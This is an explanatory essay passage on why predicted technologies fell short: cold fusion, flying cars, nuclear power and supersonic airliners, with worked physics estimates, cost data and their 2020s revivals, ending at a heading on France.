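The panel's final report was milder than its reputation suggests. Norman Ramsey, the panel's co-chairman and a new Nobel laureate in physics, threatened to resign unless his colleagues added a preamble. It noted that even proponents could not produce the effect reliably, so they could dismiss any failed experiment as one of the times the effect did not occur. The panel therefore could not say that every claim had been disproved. It opposed a special programme but supported modest funding for careful experiments. The state of Utah was more hopeful and opened a National Cold Fusion Institute that August, which closed in 1991.

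### Later tests

After a group of scientists persuaded the government to look again at cold fusion, the US Department of Energy produced its *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004). Its 18 reviewers split about evenly on whether the cells produced excess heat, according to The Kurzweil Library's *US review rekindles cold fusion debate* (2004). Two-thirds of those who commented on whether nuclear reactions were taking place found the evidence inconclusive, one reviewer found it convincing and the rest were somewhat convinced, as *DoE publishes review of cold fusion* reports. These verdicts are more favourable than cold fusion's popular image would suggest, but the reviewers based them on papers and presentations and did not run experiments.

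From 2015, Google spent around $10 million on new experiments, funding about 12 projects involving some 30 researchers, and kept the programme confidential until 2019. The researchers built more accurate instruments for measuring heat and tried to recreate the conditions that proponents considered necessary. Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues (2019) reported in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* that their efforts "have yet to yield any evidence of such an effect". They did not consider the matter closed, because it was hard to keep the palladium full of deuterium. Berlinguette told Discover, in *What Is Cold Fusion?*, that this state is too unstable for reliable measurements.

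Berlinguette's group at the University of British Columbia (UBC) then built a device that produces fusion in a metal, though by a well-understood method. UBC's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) describes a bench-top reactor that fires deuterium ions into a palladium target, where some of them hit deuterium already in the metal and fuse. An electrochemical cell attached to the target pushes in more deuterium, using one volt to achieve what would otherwise take 800 atmospheres of pressure. This raised the fusion rate by 15 percent on average.

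The device produces about a billionth of a watt from 15 watts of input, according to Nature Asia, so it would need to improve about 15-billion-fold to break even. By the calculation above, even that output corresponds to several hundred neutrons per second, so the neutrons from a cell that really produced a watt by ordinary deuterium fusion would have been very hard to miss.

### What the remaining proponents argue

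Messinger and colleagues argue that the failed tests of 1989 were not true replications, because Fleischmann and Pons had not published enough detail for anyone to copy their experiment. They also cite the MIT physicist Peter Hagelstein, who recalls that the two chemists reported excess heat in only 10 to 20 percent of their cathodes and that MIT tested just one cathode.

This is a fair criticism of MIT's test. If one cell in ten works, a laboratory with a single cell will miss the effect nine times out of ten, and Harwell's eleven cells would all fail 31 percent of the time (0.9¹¹). But laboratories in Idaho and Berlin tested roughly thirty more cells without finding heat. With those at MIT, Caltech and Harwell, that makes about 47 cells, and the chance that all of them would fail is below 1 percent (0.9⁴⁷). The calculation assumes that these cells were close enough to the Utah design, which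 proponents deny.

Proponents have suggested that the failed experiments had too little deuterium in the palladium. In the early 1990s, American and Japanese groups reported that excess heat appears only when the metal holds at least 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom. The 1989 panel had found ratios between 0.7 and 1.1 in both successful and unsuccessful experiments, which counts against a simple threshold, though many of those measurements were poor. Some proponents also claim to have found the missing helium. *Two-level systems coupled to an oscillator*, a theoretical paper on the proponents' side, cites evidence of one helium-4 atom for about every 24 MeV of excess heat, which matches the energy expected from fusion. It also reports that essentially no energetic particles accompany the heat, so the explanation still requires an unknown nuclear process. Helium from the air had already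 misled Paneth and Peters, and it misled another researcher in 1989.

The most interesting recent evidence concerns radiation rather than heat. *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils* (Feldman, 2026) reports an experiment suggesting that the surrounding metal affects how deuterium fuses at very low beam energies. This could be important physics, but the researchers used a beam to drive the nuclei together, and the result does not show that a cell of heavy water can produce useful heat.

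Messinger and colleagues also argue that wrongly dismissing a cheap, clean source of energy would do so much harm that the panel should have asked for convincing evidence against cold fusion, not just noted the lack of convincing evidence for it. That is a good reason to fund some experiments, but not a reason to believe the claim. Besides Google, funders have included the European Union, which committed nearly €10 million from 2020, and ARPA-E, a US agency for high-risk energy research, which later gave about $10 million to eight projects. Messinger and Metzler disclose that they belong to one of the funded teams. ARPA-E encouraged applicants to put radiation measurements ahead of heat, whereas the 1989 panel had wanted experimenters who claimed fusion heat to measure fusion products in the same cell at the same time.

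### Claims that only time can test

Fleischmann and Pons's claim was unusually easy to check. Anyone with electrodes, a battery and heavy water could try the experiment without waiting for funding. Known physics predicted how many neutrons the claimed heat should produce, and the billionfold shortfall left little room for argument about measurement errors. Many laboratories tried the experiment independently, so a mistake by one group, such as the first Texas confirmation, which stood for ten weeks, could not mislead the field for long.

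Critics had no comparable way to test Homi Bhabha's 1955 prediction of controlled fusion within two decades. No experiment in 1955 could show what engineers would achieve by 1975, so skeptics could only describe the obstacles and wait. Some claims fall in between, such as the National Ignition Facility designers' prediction about ignition, which was definite but could only be tested with a giant laser that took years to build.

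The Utah press release claimed that the cells produced fusion heat and forecast that the technology would be easy to develop. The forecast depended on the claim, so once other laboratories had undermined the claim, nobody needed to wait to see whether the forecast came true. Skeptics cannot dismiss a forecast this way when it does not depend on a doubtful claim about the present.

Cold fusion has since become harder to refute, because its remaining defenders mostly propose that some unidentified process produces heat under conditions nobody can yet specify. As Ramsey explained in the preamble, no single failed experiment can rule that out. A working reactor would immediately prove them right. Clean Planet, a Japanese company founded in 2012, has been working with a boiler manufacturer since 2021 to develop industrial boilers based on the effect. But at the start of 2026, neither it nor anyone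 else had released a working prototype. Without one, the case against cold fusion can only strengthen gradually, as it has for 37 years.

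## Why do people not commute in flying cars?

Unlike cold fusion, flying cars work. Engineers built the first ones in the 1930s, and by the end of 1956 the US government had certified two designs as airworthy. Yet almost nobody commutes in one. A machine that both flies and drives tends to do both badly, and it needs a lot of power to take off without a runway. Private flying is also expensive, difficult and dangerous. Regulation added to these problems, but it probably doesn't explain why small aircraft never replaced cars.

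### An airplane in every garage

The best-known prediction of flying cars is Henry Ford's, from Forbes magazine of 1 March 1940: "Mark my word: A combination airplane and motor car is coming." It appears in *Henry Ford Quotations* (2025), a list of remarks that staff at The Henry Ford museum have traced to reliable sources. In September 1941 Ford told the Detroit Times that he could picture a time when almost every family would have a small plane in the back yard. He gave no date for either prediction, so they can't be proved wrong.

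Ford had already tried to build a plane for the masses, the single-seat "Flivver" of 1926. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the project ended when its only test pilot, Harry Brooks, died in a crash in February 1928.

American Heritage's *An Airplane In Every Garage*, a history written around 1980, describes a 1945 Saturday Evening Post study that forecast between three and fifteen million personal planes after the war. The Civil Aeronautics Administration, the US regulator, predicted between 400,000 and two million within a decade. These forecasts had some basis. Cars had spread just as quickly within living memory, huge numbers of people had learned to fly during the war, and in one survey 43.5 percent of business and professional people expected to own a plane.

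Americans bought 33,254 personal planes in 1946, five times as many as in any earlier year. Sales halved in 1947 and halved again in 1948. Ten years of sales at the 1946 rate would have added about 330,000 planes, still fewer than the regulator's lowest estimate.

Inventors also built planes that could drive. In 1936 a test pilot landed an autogyro, a forerunner of the helicopter, in a small park in Washington, folded its rotor blades and drove it to the Commerce Department, which had paid for it. On the road it cruised at 25 miles per hour, half the speed of an ordinary Ford. According to American Heritage, clutches, brakes and lights made these machines too heavy to fly well, while their light bodies and small wheels made them poor cars.

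Moulton Taylor, a former navy engineer, came closest to selling flying cars in large numbers. His Aerocar towed its folded wings like a trailer, and the driver could turn it into a plane in under 15 minutes. According to the Museum of Flight's *Taylor Aerocar III*, Taylor completed the prototype in 1949, the regulator certified it in December 1956, and the company built only six. EAA's museum page *1949 Taylor Aerocar* gives the initial price as $25,000, roughly ten times that of an ordinary new car. Robert Fulton's Airphibian, which didn't sell either, won approval in 1950, as a museum text on Google Arts & Culture shows, although the EAA page calls Aerocars the only certified airplanes that could drive on highways.

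### How much power hovering takes

The Aerocar needed a runway. A flying car that takes off from a driveway has to rise vertically, so it must push air down hard enough to support its whole weight.

Suppose air of density *ρ* passes through rotors of total area *A* at speed *v*. The rotors move a mass *ρAv* of air each second, and in the ideal case that air ends up travelling at 2*v* below them. The thrust *T* is the mass per second times the final speed, or 2*ρAv*². The power is thrust times the speed of the air through the rotors, so

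*P* = *Tv* = *T*^(3/2) ÷ √(2*ρA*)

A 2,000 kg flying car weighs 19,620 newtons. With 10 square metres of ideal rotor, it would need about 555 kW to hover in air at sea level (1.225 kg per cubic metre). Real rotors waste some power, and at 70 percent efficiency the motors would have to supply about 790 kW. An ordinary car needs roughly 15 kW to hold 108 km/h on a level road, so even the ideal hover takes about 37 times as much power.

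Larger rotors need less power because they move more air at a lower speed, which is why helicopters have long blades. A single rotor 10 metres across would cut the ideal hovering power to about 200 kW, but it would not fit in a driveway or on a road.

Flying on wings takes much less power than hovering, because a moving wing meets a great deal of air every second. The last Aerocar weighed up to 2,100 pounds (about 950 kg) and flew on a 143-horsepower (107 kW) engine. Hovering at that weight on 10 square metres of rotor would take more than 180 kW, even with no losses.

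Hovering is even harder on battery power. If batteries storing 0.25 kilowatt-hours per kilogram made up a quarter of the 2,000 kg craft's mass, they would hold 125 kilowatt-hours, enough to hover for nine and a half minutes. Petrol delivers around 3 kilowatt-hours of useful work per kilogram, even after the engine wastes three-quarters of the fuel's energy. Designers therefore usually give electric aircraft wings, so that they hover only briefly at the start and end of a flight.

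The same physics limits where a craft can land. In the example above, the air below the rotors would reach about 200 km/h, enough to throw gravel and knock people over, so landing on a suburban street would be unsafe. Small rotors that move air this fast also tend to be loud. Fog, ice or strong gusts that only slow a driver down can ground a small aircraft.

Flying also takes skill, and attempts to make it unnecessary have had mixed results. In the 1930s Fred Weick, a government engineer, began designing the Ercoupe, a plane that resisted spinning and had no rudder pedals. The pilot turned a wheel, as in a car, and the plane banked by itself. Beginners loved it, but if a gust lifted one wing during landing, the pilot could not level the plane without also turning it, which could be fatal near the ground. Modern computers can handle such corrections far better, so the need for skill is less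 of an obstacle now.

### Did regulation stop the flying car?

The engineer and futurist J. Storrs Hall, in *Where Is My Flying Car?*, argues that there is "no technological or economic reason" why people don't have flying cars. Hall blames regulation, lawsuits and a cultural turn against using more energy. Technology Liberation Front's *The Most Important Technology Policy Book of the Past Quarter Century* (2022) quotes Hall's summary that "the Great Stagnation was really the Great Strangulation". Energy use per American grew by about 2 percent a year for two centuries, then levelled off in the 1970s. Hall says postwar predictions depended on that growth continuing.

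The Aerocar is good evidence for part of this argument. Certification took nearly eight years and about $750,000, according to *The Aerocar, a combination car and plane, makes its first public flight* (Cipalla, 2019). In 1970 the Ford Motor Company considered mass-producing the Aerocar but decided against it because of new safety and environmental rules and worries about thousands of ordinary people flying over cities. Taylor said that federal agencies rejected the Aerocar "because everybody would have one" and the agencies could not handle the traffic, according to *Your Book Review*, an anonymous reader's review of Hall's book on Astral Codex Ten.

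Ford's market study predicted sales of only about 25,000 Aerocars a year, at a time when Americans were buying more than eight million new cars annually. Even with full regulatory approval, the company expected the Aerocar to be a niche product.

The timing also counts against Hall. Sales of private planes collapsed between 1946 and 1948, decades before energy use levelled off, while household appliances kept selling well. The US government had promoted private flying for much of the 1930s and paid for the 1936 autogyro. Energy was not the main obstacle for winged machines. If the last Aerocar cruised at three-quarters power, its engine did less than three times as much work per mile as a car's.

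Lawsuits probably did hurt the industry later. US manufacturers delivered about 17,800 small aircraft and business planes in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994. That year Congress limited lawsuits over older aircraft, and production recovered to around 3,000 a year by the mid-2000s, still far too few for most households to own one. Hall also claims that the US economy would be twice its size without lawsuits, which cost about 2 percent of national income. The Roots of Progress' *Progress, stagnation, and flying cars*, a mostly admiring review, notes the economist Noah Smith's objection that saving 2 percent is not the same as growing 2 percent faster every year.

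Seliger's (2020) review offers a simpler explanation: flying is hard, uses a lot of energy and is catastrophic when it goes wrong. Accident rates support the last point. American private and business flying has roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 hours, so someone who flew for an hour a day would face about a 1 in 270 chance of a fatal accident each year, compared with about 1 in 7,000 for driving an hour a day at an average of 35 miles per hour. Better automation could narrow this gap, but regulators had good reason to worry about millions of amateur pilots.

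Cost is harder to separate from regulation. Hall calls helicopters "perfectly adequate first-generation flying cars", and anyone with a licence and enough money can buy one. Hall learned to fly a plane and a gyroplane, but found helicopters too expensive to buy. Lighter rules might have allowed manufacturers to build more aircraft and lower their prices. Hall also accepts that flying cars would require a completely new air traffic system, since the United States has about 200,000 airplanes and close to 300 million cars. Building that system would be a large technical and economic problem, which contradicts Hall's claim that there isn't one.

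Flying cars have not spread in countries with different rules from America's, which suggests that American rules are not the main barrier. This is imperfect evidence, because many countries follow similar safety standards. China has moved faster than the United States on small electric aircraft. In 2023 its regulator certified a pilotless two-seater made by EHang, and in 2025 it licensed the first commercial operators, initially for short sightseeing trips rather than commuting.

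### Electric air taxis in late 2026

The best-funded successors to the flying car are electric air taxis, which typically take off on several rotors and then cruise on wings. Neither of the leading US developers, Joby and Archer, has an FAA type certificate, the design approval required for routine commercial service.

| Company | Planned service | Earlier date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
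| Joby | First US passengers | 2024 (set in 2021) | 2027 |
| Archer | First US passengers | 2024 (set in 2021) | 2027 |
| Joby | Dubai | 2026 | First half of 2027 |
| Volocopter | Paris Olympics | 2024 | Missed; insolvent in December 2024, then sold |
| Lilium | First passengers | 2024 (set in 2021) | Insolvent in 2024 and again in 2025 |

Joby's target date for its first US passenger flights has slipped by three years over the past five, so the expected wait has shrunk from three years to about one. In July 2026, Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year-End* reported that the company was confident of meeting its 2026 date. By November, Joby and Archer had both postponed their first US passenger flights to 2027, according to *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (Ryan, 2026).

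Joby Aviation's *Joby Reports Third Quarter 2025 Financial Results* (2025) reported progress in the "final stage of certification", the testing that leads up to flights by FAA pilots. A year later, Joby expects to spend the first half of 2027 training those pilots and making more of its own test flights before the official flight tests begin. It has given no date for the certificate.

Archer has further to go. Ryan reports that its aircraft, Midnight, has permission for demonstration flights from runways, but has not yet completed a flight in which a pilot on board switches from hovering to flying on the wings, the manoeuvre that makes the design practical. Archer hopes to do this by the end of 2026. EconoTimes' *Archer Reports $274.6 Million Third-Quarter Loss on $5.1 Million Revenue* (2026) shows how much the company is spending. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Archer Aviation CEO* (2026) reports that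 Archer wants income from a newly acquired drone business to offset the cost of bringing Midnight to market.

Dubai is a useful test of Hall's argument because its government wants air taxis and has helped to prepare for them. In Joby Aviation's *Dubai Air Taxi Network Takes Flight*, the head of the city's transport authority said it was progressing towards a commercial launch in 2026. The landing sites for the first route, between the airport and Dubai Marina, are now certified. But Browning (2026), in *Dubai certifies second vertiport for Joby air taxi service*, writes that flights cannot begin until Joby's aircraft and the remaining approvals are ready. Official support has therefore not been enough to remove the delay, some of which is still regulatory.

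Dubai's commercial air taxi service will start with two aircraft, according to *Dubai targets first half of 2027 for commercial air taxi launch* (Christou, 2026). If each made 30 trips a day with four passengers, they would carry 240 people daily.

Even a successful air taxi would not fulfil Ford's prediction. Ford imagined a machine that families would own, keep at home and both drive and fly. An air taxi belongs to a company, has a professional pilot and flies between fixed sites, so passengers still need other transport at both ends. Hall thinks one of the main advantages of a flying car is that it avoids those changes of vehicle. The Dutch company PAL-V is closer to the original idea, since its vehicle is a road-going autogyro like the one that landed in Washington in 1936.

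A few people have lived as Ford predicted. Around 1980, American Heritage found 32 families at Casa de Aero, a community outside Chicago with its own airstrip, where residents kept planes in attached garages and flew to work at O'Hare. Most of the commuters were airline pilots.

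## Why did nuclear power and supersonic airliners arrive without transforming energy and travel?

Nuclear power and supersonic airliners got much further than flying cars. By the end of 1976, utilities in many countries were selling nuclear electricity, and travellers could buy a ticket on Concorde. Both technologies worked, but forecasts of how widely they would be adopted and how much they would change energy and travel were wrong. US officials had expected the country to have at least eight times as much nuclear capacity in 2000 as it did. They had also expected demand for hundreds of supersonic airliners by 1990, but only 14 Concordes ever entered airline service.

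### What "too cheap to meter" meant

On 16 September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told an audience of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same passage he predicted an end to great famines, effortless travel and much longer lives. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* explains "too cheap to meter" as a low fixed monthly fee for as many kilowatts as the customer wanted, so the phrase did not have to mean free electricity.

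Defenders of the nuclear industry have argued that Strauss was talking about fusion, which the AEC was then researching in secret. *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history by Thomas Wellock of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, rejects this claim. Wellock found nothing in Strauss's papers to support it. Days after the speech, radio reporters asked Strauss about the phrase and about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors. Strauss repeated the forecast and said the day might be "close at hand". In 1955, when he could discuss fusion publicly, he called it a very long-range prospect.

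Strauss had told the science writers that he was speaking for himself and that a serious government body should not make predictions. The electricity industry disliked the slogan from the start. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. His objection was good, since even a utility with free fuel has to pay for power stations, wires and staff. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, a 1994 government article by Gielecki and Hewlett, reports that capital costs typically make up 60 to 70 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity. Strauss's remark is therefore poor evidence of what experts expected, and the AEC's official projections are a better test.

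### Forecasts for 2000

The AEC's first projections erred in both directions. In the 1950s it predicted that the United States would have 2 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity by 1960, but according to Time, the agency later admitted the country would be lucky to have 0.75 GW. In 1962 it projected 40 GW by 1980, when the country actually had about 52 GW.

By then the commission had become much more ambitious. Resources for the Future, a research institute, reported that utilities planned 30 new nuclear plants in the first nine and a half months of 1967, while the AEC kept raising its long-range projection. In 1972 the AEC forecast between 825 and 1,500 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000. The country had about 98 GW in 2000, 12 percent of the lower figure.

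The lower figure also slightly exceeded the combined capacity of all US power stations in 2000, including coal and gas plants. The forecasters had therefore overestimated the demand for electricity as well as the appeal of reactors. Gielecki and Hewlett report that US demand grew by 8.3 percent a year from 1950 to 1973 and by 2.9 percent a year from 1974 to 1993. Over the 27 years from 1973 to 2000, demand would have grown 8.6-fold at the first rate (1.083²⁷) but only 2.2-fold at the second.

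Other forecasters made the same mistake. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences shows that several models from the early 1970s greatly overestimated total US energy use in 2000, because they extrapolated from years of cheap oil. French planners expected their country to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but actual use was around 430, according to Global Chance, a French energy group.

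Nuclear reactors produced a record 2,702 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), an industry report from the World Nuclear Association. But their share of the world's electricity fell from about 17 percent in the mid-1990s to 9 percent in 2025, because other sources grew faster.

### Why reactors became so expensive

Utilities needed fewer new power stations of any kind because demand was growing more slowly, but they stopped choosing nuclear ones more because of cost than demand. Gielecki and Hewlett give costs for 75 US plants in 1982 dollars per kilowatt of capacity. These are "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if each plant had been built in one night.

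| Construction began | Plants | First estimate | Final cost | Final cost ÷ first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 298 | 623 | 2.1 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 361 | 1,062 | 2.9 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 404 | 1,407 | 3.5 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 594 | 1,891 | 3.2 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 615 | 2,346 | 3.8 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 794 | 2,132 | 2.7 |

Utilities kept raising their initial cost estimates for new nuclear plants, but never by enough. The initial estimates for plants begun in 1974–75 were still slightly below the final cost of plants begun in 1966–67. Even when a plant was 90 percent complete, its final cost typically exceeded the estimate by about 14 percent.

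Interest made the real bill higher. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, argue that overnight costs are misleading for this reason, because reactors take years to build and earn nothing until they start. If a builder spends a sum *C* evenly over *T* years and borrows all of it at an annual interest rate *r*, the debt on completion is

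*C* × [(1 + *r*)^*T* − 1] ÷ [*T* × ln(1 + *r*)]

At 8 percent interest, a plant with an overnight cost (the cost before interest) of $5 billion would cost $6.1 billion if it took five years to build and $8.2 billion if it took twelve. The extra seven years would add $2.1 billion in interest, even if the builders used no more labour or concrete.

Changing safety rules caused some of the delays. The Institute for Progress's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) notes that the number of official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied new requirements to plants already under construction, so crews had to remove or alter finished work. In a 1980 study, craft workers lost 11 hours a week to a lack of materials or tools and almost six more to redoing work.

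Some of the new rules followed accidents. The Cato Institute, a think tank usually critical of regulation, cites a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire burned a room containing the cables for several safety systems that were supposed to back each other up, and regulators responded with stricter fire standards. Whether such rules were worth their cost is unknown.

It is also unclear how much of the increase regulation caused. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, traced 72 percent of the cost increase for one common reactor type between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. The Institute for Progress cites their study as showing that regulation caused at least 30 percent of the increase in plant costs. But the study's figure of roughly 30 percent covers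 only the containment building, the steel and concrete structure around the reactor, and only direct interference by safety inspections and checks. Safety rules also influenced other design changes, so regulation's full share could be higher.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted, made these problems worse, but the decline had already begun. Koomey and colleagues point out that 40 percent of US project cancellations came before the accident.

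US utilities also ordered mostly custom-built plants, and moved to much larger ones before they had much experience with small ones. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose for all four of the standard reactor designs that US utilities built in the largest numbers, even though a standard design should allow builders to learn from repetition. In three cases the first plant was the cheapest. Plants with the same reactor still differed in other ways, so this was an imperfect test of standardisation.

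### France and South Korea

France offers a much cleaner test because, from the early 1970s, its state-owned utility built 58 reactors in a few standard series, with stable regulation and little effective public opposition. Grubler (2012) reports in *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* that the reactors took an average of 76 months to build, compared with 108 in a US sample. By 2000 they produced close to 80 percent of the country's electricity.

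French reactors still became more expensive, though researchers disagree about how much. Grubler estimated that the real cost per kilowatt rose by a factor of 2.5, or nearly three with the last series included. *Revisiting the Costs Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2015) used later figures from the state auditor and found a factor of only 1.5, compared with seven in the United States. Koomey and colleagues, including Grubler, object that the auditor left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. Adding that sum would raise the total by about 14 percent, but how much it would steepen the trend depends on which reactors incurred those costs.

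The two French studies agree better on the causes. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that costs fell as the utility built more reactors of a similar type, and rose with reactor size. Grubler mainly blames the decision to modify a proven American design and then replace it with a new French one. The most recent French reactor, Flamanville 3, was another new design. Its overnight cost came to more than $10,000 per kilowatt, according to Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*

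South Korea's results are better still, if they are accurate. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and found that costs fell continuously only in South Korea. In a summary with the same title, the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank where two of the three worked, points out that the country began by importing large, proven reactors and that a single utility designs, builds and runs them all. Koomey and colleagues reply that the South Korean figures come from that utility and that no independent body has audited them.

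Chinese data partly support the Korean figures. Liu and colleagues found that nuclear construction costs in China have halved since 2000, which they attribute to standard designs, domestic suppliers and steady policy. The Cato Institute puts costs at about $2,800 per kilowatt in both countries, compared with $8,000 to $11,000 for recent Western projects, but warns that the data are not very transparent. Lower wages explain part of the gap. Even in these two countries, a nuclear plant costs two to three times as much to build as a coal plant of the same capacity.

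In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke (2026) concludes that the increase in American reactor costs was a policy choice, because other countries avoided it. The comparison does show that reactors need not become several times more expensive as a country builds more of them. But better policy would not have made the AEC's 1972 forecast come true, because Americans never needed that much electricity.

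### How many supersonic airliners did forecasters expect?

Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962. The manufacturers forecast a market for about 350, and by the late 1960s airlines had taken out options on more than 70. The US government responded with a larger, faster design, the Boeing 2707, meant to carry over 250 passengers at 2.7 times the speed of sound. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expected demand for 500 supersonic airliners by 1990, and airlines reserved 122 of the Boeings.

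These forecasts had a good precedent. Jets had begun to replace propeller airliners in the late 1950s, and passengers preferred them because they were faster. Airlines had bought each faster generation of aircraft so far, and they did not want competitors to get the next one first. However, an option on a supersonic airliner cost little and did not oblige an airline to buy.

Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in March 1971, and it never flew. Concorde entered service in January 1976 with British Airways and Air France, both state-owned, and each eventually had seven. No other airline bought one. The Soviet Union's Tupolev Tu-144 made only 55 passenger flights, in 1977 and 1978.

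### Fuel and wave drag

An aircraft disturbs the air, and the disturbance travels at the speed of sound. If the aircraft is slower than that, the air ahead starts to move aside before it arrives, but if it is faster, the disturbance can't get ahead of it and the air piles up into shock waves. Making these waves takes energy, which adds a force on the aircraft called wave drag.

Designers measure an aircraft's efficiency in the air by its lift-to-drag ratio, *L*/*D*. In level flight the lift equals the weight *W*, so the drag is *W* ÷ (*L*/*D*). If the engines convert a fraction *η* of the fuel's energy into useful work, then

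fuel energy per kilometre ∝ *W* ÷ (*η* × *L*/*D*)

Concorde had a lift-to-drag ratio of about 7 at cruising speed, compared with about 17 for an early Boeing 747, which entered service in 1970. Concorde's engines were more efficient, at about 40 percent compared with 32 percent for the 747's, because jet engines work well at high speed. Multiplying the lift-to-drag ratio by engine efficiency gives 2.8 for Concorde and 5.4 for the 747, so Concorde needed nearly twice as much fuel to move each tonne the same distance.

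Concorde was also heavier per passenger. It weighed 185 tonnes at take-off, half of which was fuel, and had about 100 seats, or 1.85 tonnes per seat. The 747 weighed about 330 tonnes and had around 370 seats, or 0.9 tonnes per seat. With twice the weight per seat and twice the fuel burned per tonne, Concorde used about four times as much fuel per seat.

Oil was cheap when the designers made these choices, but its price roughly quadrupled during the crisis that began in October 1973. That hurt Concorde, but Pan Am and TWA, its largest potential customers, had already dropped their options that January. Both airlines were already flying 747s, which made money by carrying many passengers at low fares.

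### The sonic boom and the end of Concorde

A supersonic aircraft trails a cone of shock waves, and people on the ground hear a bang as the cone sweeps over them. This happens along the entire supersonic route, not just where the aircraft first passes the speed of sound. Concorde's boom covered a strip up to 100 kilometres wide. In 1964 the US government tested public tolerance by flying supersonic military aircraft over Oklahoma City about eight times a day for six months. By the end, about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms.

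In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land in the United States, and many other countries had similar rules. Concorde could still fly over land below the speed of sound, but it was then less efficient than an ordinary jet and saved no time. It also could not cross the Pacific without refuelling, since its range was about 7,000 kilometres and Tokyo is 8,800 kilometres from Los Angeles.

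The ban alone cannot explain why Concorde sold so poorly, because it hardly affected flights between Europe and New York. Concorde could fly nearly all of that route at full speed, cutting the trip from seven or eight hours to about three and a half, and the route had many wealthy travellers. Even there, the two airlines could use only a few aircraft. But the FAA had proposed the ban in 1970, so airlines already had reason to expect a smaller market when they gave up their options to buy Concorde. With more routes, manufacturers might also have earned enough to develop a more efficient successor.

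British Airways made an operating profit on Concorde for much of its life, partly because the British government had absorbed its development costs. A return ticket between London and New York eventually cost around $10,000. In July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed outside Paris and killed 113 people. Flights resumed in November 2001, during the slump in air travel after the September 11 attacks. In April 2003 both airlines announced they would retire the aircraft because of weak demand and rising maintenance costs, and the last passenger flight landed that October.

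### The revivals

Companies that run AI data centres have become important new customers for nuclear power. According to an interview published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Microsoft wants to reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island, while Amazon and Google are investing in small modular reactors. Microsoft's agreement, signed in 2024, covers an 835-megawatt unit that closed in 2019 for economic reasons; the 1979 accident happened in a different unit. The unit's owner plans to restart it in 2027. Reopening it would add only 0.2 percent to the world's nuclear capacity and would not show that anyone can build new reactors cheaply.

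Actual construction is happening mainly elsewhere. According to the World Nuclear Association, construction began on eleven reactors in 2025, nine in China and two in Russia. The association says three reactors joined the grid that year, while a rival report cited in RenewEconomy's *Another miserable year for nuclear power as renewables surge* puts the number at four. Operators closed seven. World Nuclear News' *Fresh record set for nuclear generation in 2025* reports that 38 countries have endorsed a goal of tripling nuclear capacity by 2050. The World Nuclear Association calculates that meeting this goal would require starting about six times as many reactors each year by the mid-2030s.

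The most recent large reactors completed in the United States, two at Vogtle in Georgia, began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. The International Panel on Fissile Materials puts their final cost at about $16.5 billion per gigawatt, double the estimate that state regulators had relied on. The owners of a sister project in South Carolina abandoned it after spending $9 billion.

Small modular reactors are meant to avoid this problem. They produce up to about 300 megawatts, and factories would make many of their parts in series. Russia has run two small reactors on a barge since 2020, and China's first small high-temperature plant began commercial operation in 2023. These plants show that small reactors work, but not that series production makes them cheap. The best-known American project, NuScale's plant in Idaho, was cancelled in 2023 after its estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to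 $9.3 billion. In 2025 Ontario approved the first of four 300-megawatt units, with a target date of 2030. The reactors planned for Google and Amazon are due in the 2030s, so nobody knows yet what they will cost.

Supersonic flight has political support again too. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the overland ban within 180 days and replace it with a noise limit, with the final standard due within two years. Lifting the ban could open many routes, but it would not reduce fuel use.

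The leading American developer is Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company. In January 2025 its small test aircraft, XB-1, flew faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground. This is possible because sound travels at about 340 metres per second in the warm air near the ground but only about 295 in the cold air at cruising height. An aircraft can fly up to about 15 percent faster than the local speed of sound and still be slower than sound at ground level, so its shock waves bend upwards before they reach the ground. At that speed, passengers would travel about a third faster than on an ordinary jet, whereas Concorde flew more than twice as fast as one.

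Boom's planned airliner, Overture, is meant to carry 60 to 80 passengers at 1.7 times the speed of sound over the ocean. In 2021 the company said Overture would fly in 2026 and carry passengers in 2029. It has not flown, and it depends on a new engine that Boom is developing itself. Airlines have placed about 130 orders and pre-orders, but Concorde's history shows that such orders may not lead to sales. In December 2025 Boom announced that it would help pay for the aircraft by selling a version of its engine technology as a gas turbine for data centres. The first order was for 29 turbines.

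### Did nuclear power transform France?

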